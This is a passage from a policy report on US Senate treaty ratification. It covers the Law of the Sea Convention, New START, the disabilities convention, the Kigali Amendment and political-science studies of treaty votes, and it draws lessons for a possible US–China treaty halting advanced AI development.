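President Nixon proposed a treaty on the oceans in 1970, and governments negotiated one between 1973 and 1982. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), naval powers wanted to stop coastal countries from expanding their claims to the sea, and developing countries wanted access to the minerals on the deep seabed. Under the convention, a country's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from its coast, and it controls fishing and drilling out to 200 miles. Its rights to the seabed can extend further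 if its continental shelf does. Off northern Alaska, the American shelf could extend at least 600 miles.

No country owns the seabed beyond the continental shelves. To mine there under the convention, a company needs a member country to sponsor it and a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which is based in Kingston, Jamaica, and had fewer than 40 staff in 2007.

Under the convention, companies that mine the deep seabed pay fees to the Authority. A country that extracts oil, gas or minerals from its own shelf more than 200 miles from shore owes a royalty, which starts a few years after production begins and rises to 7%. The Authority distributes the royalty among member countries.

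Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982. He objected that its mining rules would discourage mining, force companies to hand over technology, give liberation movements a share of the proceeds and let amendments take effect without American consent. Hillary Clinton summarised these objections as secretary of state, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Law of the Sea Convention (Treaty Doc. 103-39)* (2013). In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the rest of the convention, including its rules on navigation.

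Senators later argued about whether better mining rules would have satisfied Reagan. Jim DeMint of South Carolina and David Vitter of Louisiana, both Republicans, quoted a diary entry from June 1982 in which Reagan wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in 2007 that the revised treaty was acceptable. The diary is good evidence of Reagan's view in 1982, but he was not judging the rules that negotiators wrote 12 years later.

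Those rules came from an agreement that George H. W. Bush's administration initiated and Bill Clinton's signed in July 1994. It removed the forced transfer of technology and the limits on how much companies could mine. It also guaranteed the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's Council. The Council decides the most important questions by consensus, so the United States could block any decision that would create a substantive obligation for it. Hillary Clinton told the committee that no other country has a guaranteed permanent seat.

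In 1994 the United States signed only the new agreement, though senators and journalists often say it signed the convention. Bill Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October, a month before Republicans won control of it. Jesse Helms then became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which held its first hearings on the convention in October 2003, after he had left the Senate.

### Two committee votes, 2004 and 2007

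George W. Bush's administration listed the convention as one of five "urgent" treaties, and Richard Lugar, the committee's new chairman, took up all five. In more than four months the committee received one message opposing the convention, from a private individual. It approved the treaty 19 to 0 on 25 February 2004. That April, all eight living former legal advisers to the State Department urged Senate leaders to act, according to the American Society of International Law's *The United States and the 1982 Law of the Sea Treaty*.

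The Senate eventually approved the other four treaties. Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader, declined to bring up the convention, and it went back to committee at the end of the year. Lugar, recalling this in 2012, gave no reason for Frist's decision.

Bush again asked the Senate to approve the convention in May 2007, when Democrats had a narrow majority. The committee held two hearings and on 31 October approved the convention by 17 to 4. Six of its ten Republicans voted yes, including Lugar, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. DeMint, Vitter, Norm Coleman of Minnesota and Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted no. The committee received letters of support from more than 30 companies, trade associations and campaign groups, and letters of opposition from five organisations.

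The committee's Republicans were much friendlier to the treaty than their party was. The day after the vote, The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders were already collecting signatures on a letter against it. They wanted 34 names, which would prove they could block the treaty and might persuade Bush and the Democrats to put off a floor vote. DeMint thought they had "a good shot" at 34, which would have been about 70% of the Senate's Republicans.

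Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, never scheduled a vote. ABA Journal's *Stuck in Port* attributed the delay to doubts that the treaty could get 67 votes. A Republican president was asking a Democratic Senate to approve a treaty, as Reagan had with the INF Treaty, but this time the Senate's Republican leaders opposed him. A Republican president who signed a halt treaty in 2027 could not assume that his party's senators would support it.

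Supporters then missed what was probably their best chance. Democrats held 60 seats for part of 2009 and 2010, so they needed only seven Republicans, and four of the six who had voted yes in committee were still in the Senate. But Barack Obama's administration listed the convention among 17 treaties without giving it priority. Lugar could find only one official mention of it by Obama in those two years, a line in an order on ocean policy.

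### Kerry's hearings in 2012

John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who now chaired the committee, opened a new round of hearings on 23 May 2012. He said he did not intend to hold a vote before the November election. Several colleagues had told him they would be more comfortable if he waited, and he wanted to keep the treaty out of the presidential race.

His first witnesses were Clinton, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta and General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Dempsey testified that every chairman of the Joint Chiefs and every chief of naval operations since 1994 had supported the convention. American forces relied on customary law, the unwritten rules that countries follow by long practice. He called this "a shaky basis" for national security because customs can change. Panetta argued that if the United States stayed out, some 160 other countries would decide the rules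 without it. Six more senior officers, including the head of the Navy, testified in June.

Business leaders mostly wanted legal certainty. The chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which hoped to mine the seabed, wrote that his company could not justify investing billions of dollars without rights established under the treaty. AT&T wanted better protection for undersea cables. The American Petroleum Institute supported the convention, and so did the main labour federation and two environmental groups that rarely agree with the institute, Oceana and the World Wildlife Fund.

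Only two of the 17 witnesses opposed the treaty. James Inhofe of Oklahoma and other senators had asked for four opponents, and Kerry invited all four, but only Donald Rumsfeld, the former defence secretary, and Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation agreed to come (Kerry 2012).

Opponents could block the treaty without winning the hearings. Lugar read out newspaper articles by Frank Gaffney, a conservative campaigner, and Ed Feulner, the president of the Heritage Foundation, so that the witnesses could answer them. Clinton called the opposition "based in ideology and mythology" and joked about people who expected black helicopters. The mockery probably did not help with Republican senators whose voters took the same worries seriously.

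### Sovereignty, payments and lawsuits

DeMint claimed in a letter to Reid that the convention could leave American sovereignty "subjugated in many areas to a supranational government", according to TheBlaze (2012). He and Vitter had made the case in more detail in 2007, pointing out that the United States would have one vote among more than 150 in the Authority's Assembly and no veto, while paying 22% of the Authority's costs.

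The committee's majority replied that the Assembly, acting alone, could not impose much on the United States. Binding obligations needed consensus in the Council, and budget decisions had to follow the recommendations of a finance committee on which the United States would have a seat. DeMint and Vitter were right about the Assembly, but the Council had more power over US obligations. The majority had the stronger argument, but it persuaded few of the doubters.

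The halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also rely on an American veto. A veto reassures senators who fear being outvoted, but some of the convention's opponents objected to having an international authority at all. Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire wrote that "No international organization owns the seas", Saving Seafood (2012) reported. Senators who object to an international authority over the seabed may object more strongly to one that could inspect American data centres.

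Opponents also described the royalties as a tax on Americans that would benefit hostile governments. In a press release republished by Vote Smart, a senator put the cost at billions of dollars. Campaign material in Hawaii Free Press's *34 Senators Oppose Law of the Sea Treaty* put it at trillions, with some of the money going to state sponsors of terrorism.

Clinton answered that the money would go to member countries, not the United Nations, and that the United States could veto how the Authority distributed it. The royalty would apply only to production beyond 200 miles, a limit that DeMint and Vitter left out of their 2007 objection. Clinton argued that companies would not drill there without the treaty, so the choice was between a small royalty on new production and no production. Her claim that the convention contained no taxes was correct but somewhat incomplete, since the government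 would have to collect the money for the royalty, most likely from the companies.

The objection about lawsuits had a precedent. Ireland had used the convention to sue the United Kingdom over a nuclear plant on land, and the convention's tribunal accepted jurisdiction. DeMint and Vitter warned that foreign governments could use the pollution clauses in the same way against American factories and power stations, and called the convention a "backdoor Kyoto", after the climate treaty. They added that other countries would ignore the rules while the United States obeyed them. Senators would make the same argument about China and a halt treaty.

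The majority replied that countries only had to take international rules on land-based pollution "into account", that a government could be sued only over specific rules that applied to it, and that no such rules applied to the United States. The committee also planned to use the convention's opt-out for disputes over military activities and to declare that each country alone decides which of its activities are military. DeMint and Vitter expected a tribunal to make that decision itself, because the declaration was not in the treaty. The majority had read the text carefully, but its argument depended on future judges reading it the same way. The convention allows reservations only where it expressly permits them, so the Senate could not exempt the United States from the clauses that worried DeMint and Vitter.

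### Thirty-four pledges

DeMint revived the 2007 tactic while Kerry was holding hearings. By mid-July 2012, 31 Republicans had signed his letter to Reid pledging to oppose the treaty. On 16 July Isakson wrote to Kerry that he would vote no, and Portman and Ayotte sent Reid their own letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*. These three brought the number of opponents to 34. The 53 Democrats and allied independents needed 14 Republican votes to approve the treaty, and only 13 Republicans remained uncommitted.

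Kerry had postponed the vote to protect the treaty from election politics, but the election affected the result anyway. The delay also gave opponents nearly eight weeks to collect names. Opinio Juris' *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012) noted that Portman and Ayotte both seemed to be on Mitt Romney's shortlist for vice president. They may have opposed the treaty on its merits, but anyone hoping for a place on the Republican ticket had little to gain from supporting it.

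Heritage Action (2012), a conservative campaign group, claimed to have led the lobbying. The Coalition to Preserve American Sovereignty also took some of the credit, in a statement published by River Cities' Reader (2012). It is hard to tell how many votes the campaign changed. Isakson had voted no in committee five years earlier, and Republican leaders had thought in 2007 that they could get 34 signatures. The campaign may mainly have persuaded existing opponents to commit publicly.

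The 34 senators who promised to oppose the treaty were not legally bound and could have changed their minds. Their promises settled the matter by changing what everyone else had reason to do. A majority leader who has seen 34 signatures has little reason to spend weeks of floor time on a treaty. A Republican who privately favours it has little reason to annoy his own voters for a treaty that has already lost. A senator who has signed cannot support the treaty later without breaking a public promise, even if its sponsors offer new conditions.

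Nineteen undecided senators had also written a letter about SALT II, but they asked Carter for changes in exchange for possible support. DeMint's letter contained no demands, so Kerry had nothing to negotiate. In 1999, Jon Kyl had gathered votes against the test ban quietly because his side wanted a vote it knew it would win, whereas publicity helped DeMint because he wanted to prevent a vote.

Wong and Lengell (2012) reported in *DeMint* that the treaty's main Senate supporter denied it was defeated and still planned a vote late that year. The vote never happened, and in December the Senate rejected a different UN convention, on the rights of disabled people.

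Opponents of a halt treaty could use the same method before the text was finished. If Republicans held 44 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, and 34 of them signed a letter during negotiations with China, China would have good reason to doubt that an American signature was worth any concessions. Sponsors would do better to ask wavering senators early what conditions they would need to vote yes, because a senator who has published a list of demands can still be satisfied.

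### Why the Navy and the Chamber of Commerce were not enough

At the May 2012 hearing, Kerry asked Dempsey whether joining would require the military to change any policy on the use of the oceans, and Dempsey said it would not. Kerry wanted to show that the treaty was harmless, but the answer also made it easier to see as unnecessary. Opponents argued that the Navy had managed well for decades without it, according to The Washington Times (2012). Reagan's 1983 decision to follow most of the convention had given the United States much of the benefit without a Senate vote.

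The Law of the Sea Convention also had no deadline like the one that had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It had been in force since 1994, and each further year outside it did the United States little harm that voters could see. The companies that wanted it were mostly hoping for future profits from the Arctic and the seabed, while conservative activists already opposed it and would remember how senators voted.

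Senators could not treat a halt treaty as optional in this way, because there would be no halt unless the United States joined. That would make the stakes of a vote clearer. But the treaty's sponsors would probably lack the business support that the convention had, and they could not promise that joining would change nothing.

### Seabed mining outside the convention, 2025–2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered government agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters. The agencies are relying on a 1980 law that Congress passed as a stopgap while governments negotiated the convention. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same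 time. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Its sister companies are exploring part of that area under contracts with the Authority.

NOAA found in May that the application met the law's requirements, and the company expects permitting to end by early 2027. Clinton told senators in 2012 that companies would never risk the investment without the treaty, while opponents insisted that companies could mine without it. So far the opponents look partly right, because at least one company is willing to try. But a permit would not settle who owns the minerals in the eyes of other countries, and Legal 500 warns that companies could face lawsuits in American courts and legal trouble abroad.

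The dispute has put China and Russia in the position of defending an institution that the United States helped design. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Washington of placing its own law above international law. It also reported that the Authority's Assembly would consider asking the convention's judges for an opinion on mining by non-members. The Russian delegation called on the United States to join the convention, according to *Russia Calls on US to Join UN Convention on Law of Sea* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

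More than 40 governments want a moratorium on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the risks, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Their position resembles the case for halting AI development. But a moratorium agreed among members of the International Seabed Authority would not stop a non-member from licensing its own companies, as the United States is doing. A US–China halt would have the same weakness if a third country with enough chips stayed outside it.

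A few senators still want the United States to join. Murkowski introduced a resolution in November 2023 calling on the Senate to approve the convention (Senator Murkowski's office, *Murkowski Reintroduces Resolution*, 2023). Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced another in July 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 331*, 2025). Such resolutions only state an opinion. The Senate sent Hirono's to the Foreign Relations Committee, which has had the convention itself for most of the past three decades. BillTrack50 lists 12 sponsors for the 2025 resolution, three of them Republicans: Murkowski, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Todd Young of Indiana. More Republicans might vote for the convention than would sponsor a resolution about it.

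## New START and treaty votes since 2010

On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans voting in favor. It has not approved an arms control treaty since. Barack Obama's administration negotiated New START, whereas Republican administrations had signed all five arms treaties the Senate approved between 1988 and 1997.

### What Republicans wanted in return

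Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, about 30% below the previous ceiling, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also restored verification, which had lapsed when START I expired in December 2009. The Senate had approved a 2002 treaty from George W. Bush's presidency 95 to 0 even though it had no means of verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that few people had expected New START to be contentious. The military leadership, American allies and nearly every former Republican secretary of state or defence had endorsed it.

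On 15 December 2009, before there was a treaty, 41 senators, including every Republican, wrote to Obama with their requirements for it and for modernising the nuclear weapons complex, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010). They relied heavily on a commission led by William Perry and James Schlesinger. Schlesinger had earlier briefed Republicans against the test ban. The 41 senators were seven more than the 34 needed to block a treaty, but their letter made demands that a president could meet, unlike the pledge Jim DeMint later organised against the Law of the Sea Convention.

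Jon Kyl, who had assembled the votes against the test ban in 1999, was by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate and led the bargaining over New START. In May 2010 the administration offered a ten-year, $80 billion plan for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, about $10 billion more than it had planned. It also outlined $100 billion for new missiles, submarines and bombers. In August Kyl denied that he was setting a price for his support but told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra money before the vote, which would be hard by the end of the year.

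The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 14 to 4 on 16 September. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Approves New START*, the Republicans Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson joined all 11 Democrats in voting yes. Four Republicans voted no, and Jim DeMint did not vote. Isakson had opened the session by raising concerns about missile defence, modernisation and verification, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control lobby group. The Arms Control Association reported that Corker argued Washington had been unable to monitor Russian weapons since the old treaty lapsed and that New START would restore those checks. This gave senators who distrusted Russia a good reason to vote yes, because rejecting the treaty would have left the United States with no inspectors there.

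### The December session

Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. If Obama waited for the new Congress, he would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine, and the committee would have to approve the treaty again. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new Congress began. The next day the administration sent him the revised spending plan he had asked for. Arms Control Association's *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles* reports that the plan's total had risen to $85 billion, including an extra $4.1 billion for 2012–2016, mostly to cover possible cost increases at two new facilities in Tennessee and New Mexico.

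Obama decided to seek the votes without Kyl. John Kerry, who managed the treaty on the floor, said the president was prepared to lose. On 18 November Obama appeared with Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and other Republican former officials to argue that every month without a treaty was a month without verification in Russia.

Kyl was still negotiating on 24 November 2010, when he and Corker wrote to their Republican colleagues that they could not support cuts in nuclear forces without adequate attention to modernisation (Kyl and Corker 2010, *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*). Four weeks later the two voted on opposite sides of New START.

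The Senate took up the treaty in mid-December. Kyl complained that the schedule would disrupt Christmas, and DeMint threatened to have the whole text read aloud to use up the remaining time. The motion to begin debate needed only a majority, but it passed by 66 to 32 with nine Republicans in favour, which was the first sign that the treaty could get a two-thirds vote. Republicans then proposed amendments to the text on missile defence, verification and short-range nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected all of them after supporters argued that any change would send the treaty back to Russia.

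The main dispute was over missile defence. A paragraph in the treaty's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and some Republicans feared that Russia would use it to object to American defences. The Senate rejected a proposal by John McCain of Arizona to delete the paragraph. On 18 December Obama sent Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, a letter of assurances on missile defence. The Senate also accepted a change to the resolution of ratification, from McCain, Corker and the independent Joe Lieberman, seeking assurances that Obama would deploy all four phases of his planned defences in Europe. The change did not need Russian consent.

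The outcome was still uncertain two days before the vote. On 20 December Obama wrote to Lamar Alexander, the third-ranking Republican, to confirm that his administration now projected more than $85 billion over the decade (Congressional Record (2010)). Alexander announced his support the next day, and Corker, Isakson, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, George Voinovich of Ohio and Robert Bennett of Utah quickly followed. That night the Senate voted 67 to 28 to limit debate, with 11 Republicans in favour.

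On the final vote, all 58 Democrats and allied independents voted yes. The other Republicans in favour were Lugar, Scott Brown, Thad Cochran, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg, Mike Johanns and Olympia Snowe. The three absent senators were all Republicans, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010). With 97 votes cast, the treaty needed 65, so it would have failed if seven of the 13 Republican supporters had voted no. Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich left the Senate two weeks later, which helps explain why Obama could not delay the vote.

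The Washington Times (2010) reported that no approved arms pact of its kind had received fewer yes votes than New START. Kerry had predicted a low count the day before, saying that "70 votes is yesterday's 95". New START was also the first arms control treaty the Senate had approved between an election and the start of the new Congress, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010).

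### Did the $85 billion buy the votes?

The money did not win over Kyl. The Senate accepted his two amendments to the resolution, on speeding up funds for the weapons complex and modernising missiles and bombers, but he still voted no. McCain also voted no after winning his language on missile defence. The concessions do seem to have persuaded some of their colleagues. Alexander and Corker had both tied the treaty to modernisation, and by December they could say they had obtained it. Lugar and Snowe supported the treaty before the final concessions and probably did not need them.

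Carter's promises of new missiles had won Byrd's support for SALT II in much the same way. Obama's experience also shows the risk of bargaining with a single leader, since Kyl kept raising his terms and the administration succeeded only after it went around him. A president seeking votes for a halt treaty would do better to ask each undecided Republican what they want, and to expect that some who win concessions will still vote no.

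The modernisation promise did not hold for long. The plan was to spend $85 billion on warheads and their infrastructure and $100 billion on delivery systems between 2011 and 2020 (Reif, 2013, *Fact Sheet*). When the administration later planned to reduce spending over the next ten years, Kyl accused it of breaking faith with the Republicans who had backed the treaty. Heritage Action, which quotes his complaint in *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops*, had urged senators not to trade their votes for modernisation. A president can request money, but Congress decides the amount every year, so nobody could guarantee a ten-year plan. Republicans who remember this may ask for the money before they vote, as Kyl did.

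### The disabilities convention and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Senate has voted on several contested or prominent treaties since New START. These votes show how a more polarised Senate has treated international commitments, although none of the treaties dealt with arms control.

| Treaty and date of vote | Vote | Yes votes needed | Seats held by Democrats and allied independents | Republicans for | Republicans against |
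|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 58 | 13 | 26 |
| Disabilities convention, December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 53 | 8 | 38 |
| Finland and Sweden joining NATO, August 2022 | 95–1 | 64 | 50 | Nearly all | 1 |
| Kigali Amendment, September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 50 | 21 | 27 |

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities fell five votes short in the Senate, though it should have been easy to approve. Governments negotiated it during George W. Bush's presidency, and it drew on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which his father had signed in 1990. Supporters said it would require no change in American law. McCain led the Republicans in favour, and Bob Dole, a disabled veteran of the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair on the day of the vote. Dole's endorsement had helped to carry the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but only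 eight Republicans voted for the disabilities convention.

The convention's opponents argued that a United Nations committee could interfere with American families, especially parents who taught disabled children at home. The committee can only make recommendations, and the Foreign Relations Committee had attached conditions to protect American law. Home-schooling groups nevertheless mobilised parents to call their senators, and far fewer voters called in favour. In September, 36 Republican senators had also signed a letter opposing votes on any treaty in the session after the election, two more than the number needed to block a treaty. The letter let senators cite the timing as their reason for voting no, without criticising disabled people's rights.

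Ten of the 13 Republicans who had supported New START were still in office, and only five of them (Brown, Collins, Lugar, Murkowski and Snowe) supported the disabilities convention. Alexander, Cochran, Corker, Isakson and Johanns voted no. They had accepted inspections of American nuclear bases but rejected a convention that could compel the United States to do almost nothing. Their support for New START therefore did not reflect a general willingness to approve treaties. In 2010 they could point to inspections in Russia and money for the weapons laboratories, whereas the convention's benefits to Americans were less obvious.

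The Senate never voted on whether to approve the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013, before the text was final, senators voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment meant to keep the United States out of it. Kerry, by then secretary of state, signed the treaty that September. Obama did not send it to the Senate until December 2016, about six weeks before he left office. In April 2019 Trump announced at the National Rifle Association's convention that he was withdrawing the American signature, and he asked the Senate to send the treaty back.

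The treaty leaves gun ownership within each country to national law, but gun-rights groups feared that its record-keeping rules would lead to a registry of American owners. Some Democrats from rural states also opposed it. The budget amendment got 53 votes, 19 more than opponents would need to defeat a treaty, so there was little point in scheduling a vote on the treaty itself.

### Where Republicans voted yes

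The Senate can still approve a treaty quickly when most Republicans want it. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO members signed the accession protocols in early July, and the Senate approved them on 3 August. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who wanted the United States to focus on China, cast the only vote against, and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted "present".

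This was a serious commitment, because NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Most Republican senators evidently do not object to every treaty that limits America's freedom of action. But a halt treaty would require the United States to accept restraints alongside its main rival, which is close to the opposite of joining forces with two well-armed democracies against Russia.

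The Kigali Amendment is a better test of whether Republicans will accept international limits on an American industry. It extends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons, which are strongly warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Wealthy countries must cut their use of these gases by 85% by 2036. Twenty-one Republicans, or 42% of the party's senators, voted for the amendment, compared with 31% for New START and 17% for the disabilities convention.

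Business support probably explains much of that difference. Chemical companies had already invested in substitutes, and air conditioner makers wanted to sell them abroad. Under the amendment, members will restrict trade in the gases with countries that stay out, so American firms risked losing markets if the Senate rejected it. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the amendment and could present it as a way to increase exports and factory jobs.

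The Chamber had also backed the Law of the Sea Convention, without success, but the refrigerant makers had existing factories and customers to protect. Congress had passed a law in December 2020 to make nearly the same cuts at home, so companies would bear most of the cost whether or not the United States joined. This made a yes vote much safer, because senators were not deciding whether to regulate the gases.

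Republicans still wanted the Senate to address China's status under the Montreal Protocol, which treats it as a developing country and so gives it more time to make its cuts. Dan Sullivan of Alaska proposed a declaration that the United States should seek to end that status, and the Senate adopted it unanimously. Senators would look closely at any clause of a halt treaty that gave China easier terms or later deadlines.

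Supporters of a halt treaty could try to follow the same order and pass a domestic law first. A law limiting AI training would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If it passed, the treaty would mainly bind China to limits that American companies already faced. But the refrigerant law passed because companies had a profitable substitute to sell, and developers of advanced AI would have no such substitute for superintelligence.

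### Fewer treaties of any kind

The Senate approved about 90 treaties in the Congress of 2007–2008. It approved about seven in 2009–2010, including New START, and about two in 2011–2012. In most Congresses since then, it has approved fewer than ten.

The first figure exaggerates the fall, because dozens of the 90 were agreements on extradition and legal assistance with the European Union and its individual members. Presidents have also sent the Senate fewer treaties, partly because they expect trouble there and partly because they can make many agreements without it. But the Senate has also become slower to act on routine treaties. Paul held up a group of tax treaties for most of the 2010s over financial privacy. He could do so because leaders were used to passing such treaties by unanimous consent and did not want to spend floor time on them. The Senate approved four of them by large margins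 in July 2019.

One senator's objection would not stop a treaty as important as an AI halt, since its sponsors would expect to use weeks of floor time. But many senators would have rarely voted on a contested treaty and never on a major arms agreement. Of the 13 Republicans who supported New START, only Collins and Murkowski were still in the Senate in 2026.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021 without going back to the Senate. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended inspections and data exchanges. In September 2025 he offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally replied, according to *Trump seeks new nuclear arms treaty with Russia as New START expires* (Lowenkron, 2026).

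On the day New START expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said American experts should work on a modernised replacement. The expiry left the United States and Russia without limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in more than half a century. Japan Today's *Russia is ready for new world with no nuclear arms limits* reported that Obama had urged Congress to act, but Congress did not save the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to take no drastic steps for six months while the two governments talked, though Trump's press secretary said she knew of no temporary agreement.

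The United States and Russia have not signed a successor to New START, so the Senate has nothing to consider. Daryl Kimball, who campaigned for the test ban in the 1990s, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that as of December there were no negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

Trump raised nuclear weapons with Xi Jinping and Putin when the three met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told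 reporters that the meeting might be a starting point, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported. But he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries.

Trump sounded doubtful about limits. That morning he told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. On the flight home he told Reuters that he loved the concept of limits but that it was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the United States or Russia.

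China has long refused to negotiate nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, since a cap at current levels would leave it permanently behind. Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat that condition, which may or may not signal a change. In 2023 China held one round of arms control talks with the United States, then suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. China could also object to an AI halt if its leaders thought that stopping now would preserve an American lead. But a halt would keep that lead from growing, and China could give up future systems more easily than weapons it already has.

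The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with smaller steps. The United States, Russia and China could all warn each other before missile launches. The United States and Russia already do this, as do China and Russia. China could also set up a crisis centre to match the American and Russian ones. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would not exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has. The paper warns that such a limit could be unstable without verification.

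Trump could probably agree to the first two steps without the Senate, since they would not restrict any weapons. The voluntary limit would be more contentious because the Senate declared in 1996 that it would consider significant limits on American arms only as treaties.

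## What studies of treaty votes find about party and ideology

Political scientists can rarely tell from a single vote whether party, ideology, verification or luck decided the outcome, so they have looked for patterns across many treaties. But the Senate has voted on few contested arms treaties, and much of the research on recent ones relies on the test ban and New START.

### The pivotal senator

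Researchers often begin with the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. This is the 67th senator when all 100 are ranked from most to least favourable to the treaty. If the 67th votes yes, so will the 66 ranked higher, and the treaty passes.

Suppose a senate has nine members and a treaty needs six votes. On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the members stand at −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. More liberal members like the treaty more. An ordinary bill needs only five votes, so the member at −0.1 decides it, but the treaty also needs the member at 0.2. If one of the first five objects for reasons of his own, as Jackson did to SALT II, the president must also win over the member at 0.4. If the parties then move apart and the conservatives shift to the right, the president has to satisfy a senator further from his own views,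 even though none of his supporters has changed.

For New START, the pivotal senator was the seventh most favourable Republican. For a halt treaty that all 56 Democrats supported, the pivotal senator would be the 11th most favourable Republican.

Political scientists usually take senators' positions from DW-NOMINATE, a set of scores estimated from all their recorded votes. The scores measure general conservatism, not opinions of a particular treaty. Corker and Alexander voted for New START and, two years later, against the disabilities convention, so the ranking of senators by how likely they are to support a treaty depends partly on the treaty.

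### Conservatism and party

The best-supported finding is that conservative senators resist treaties more. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015) summarise the earlier research in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*. Conservatives were less likely to support the Panama Canal treaties and arms treaties. DeLaet and Scott (2006), for example, found this for arms control from 1960 to 2001. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) found that conservatives were also more likely to attach reservations, and Krutz and Peake (2009) found that treaties took longer when the Foreign Relations Committee had a conservative chairman. Because these studies measured votes, reservations and delay, together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

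It is harder to tell whether conservative senators oppose a treaty because of their beliefs or because their party does. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions to argue that polarisation and elections explain the opposition to New START better than ideology alone. On this account, holding the vote after the midterm elections made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to break with their party.

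Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) are more cautious in *The Ratification Premium*. They show that a senator who gains politically from defeating the president's treaty behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator who gains nothing from it, so votes alone cannot distinguish political motives from hawkish views. DW-NOMINATE scores do not solve the problem, because senators who vote with their party for tactical reasons look more ideological than they are.

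Why a senator opposes a treaty may not matter much to a president counting votes until he decides what to offer. A senator worried about national security might vote yes in exchange for more defence spending, but one who mainly wants the president to lose would need some political benefit.

### How senators follow opinion in their states

Polls showed majorities for both New START and the test ban, but most Republican senators voted against them. Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, tested whether opinion in senators' own states affected their votes. National polls have too few respondents in most states to give reliable state figures, so he combined three polls on New START and estimated how support varied with gender, age, race, education and the politics of each state. He then applied those results to census data on each state's population to estimate support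 there.

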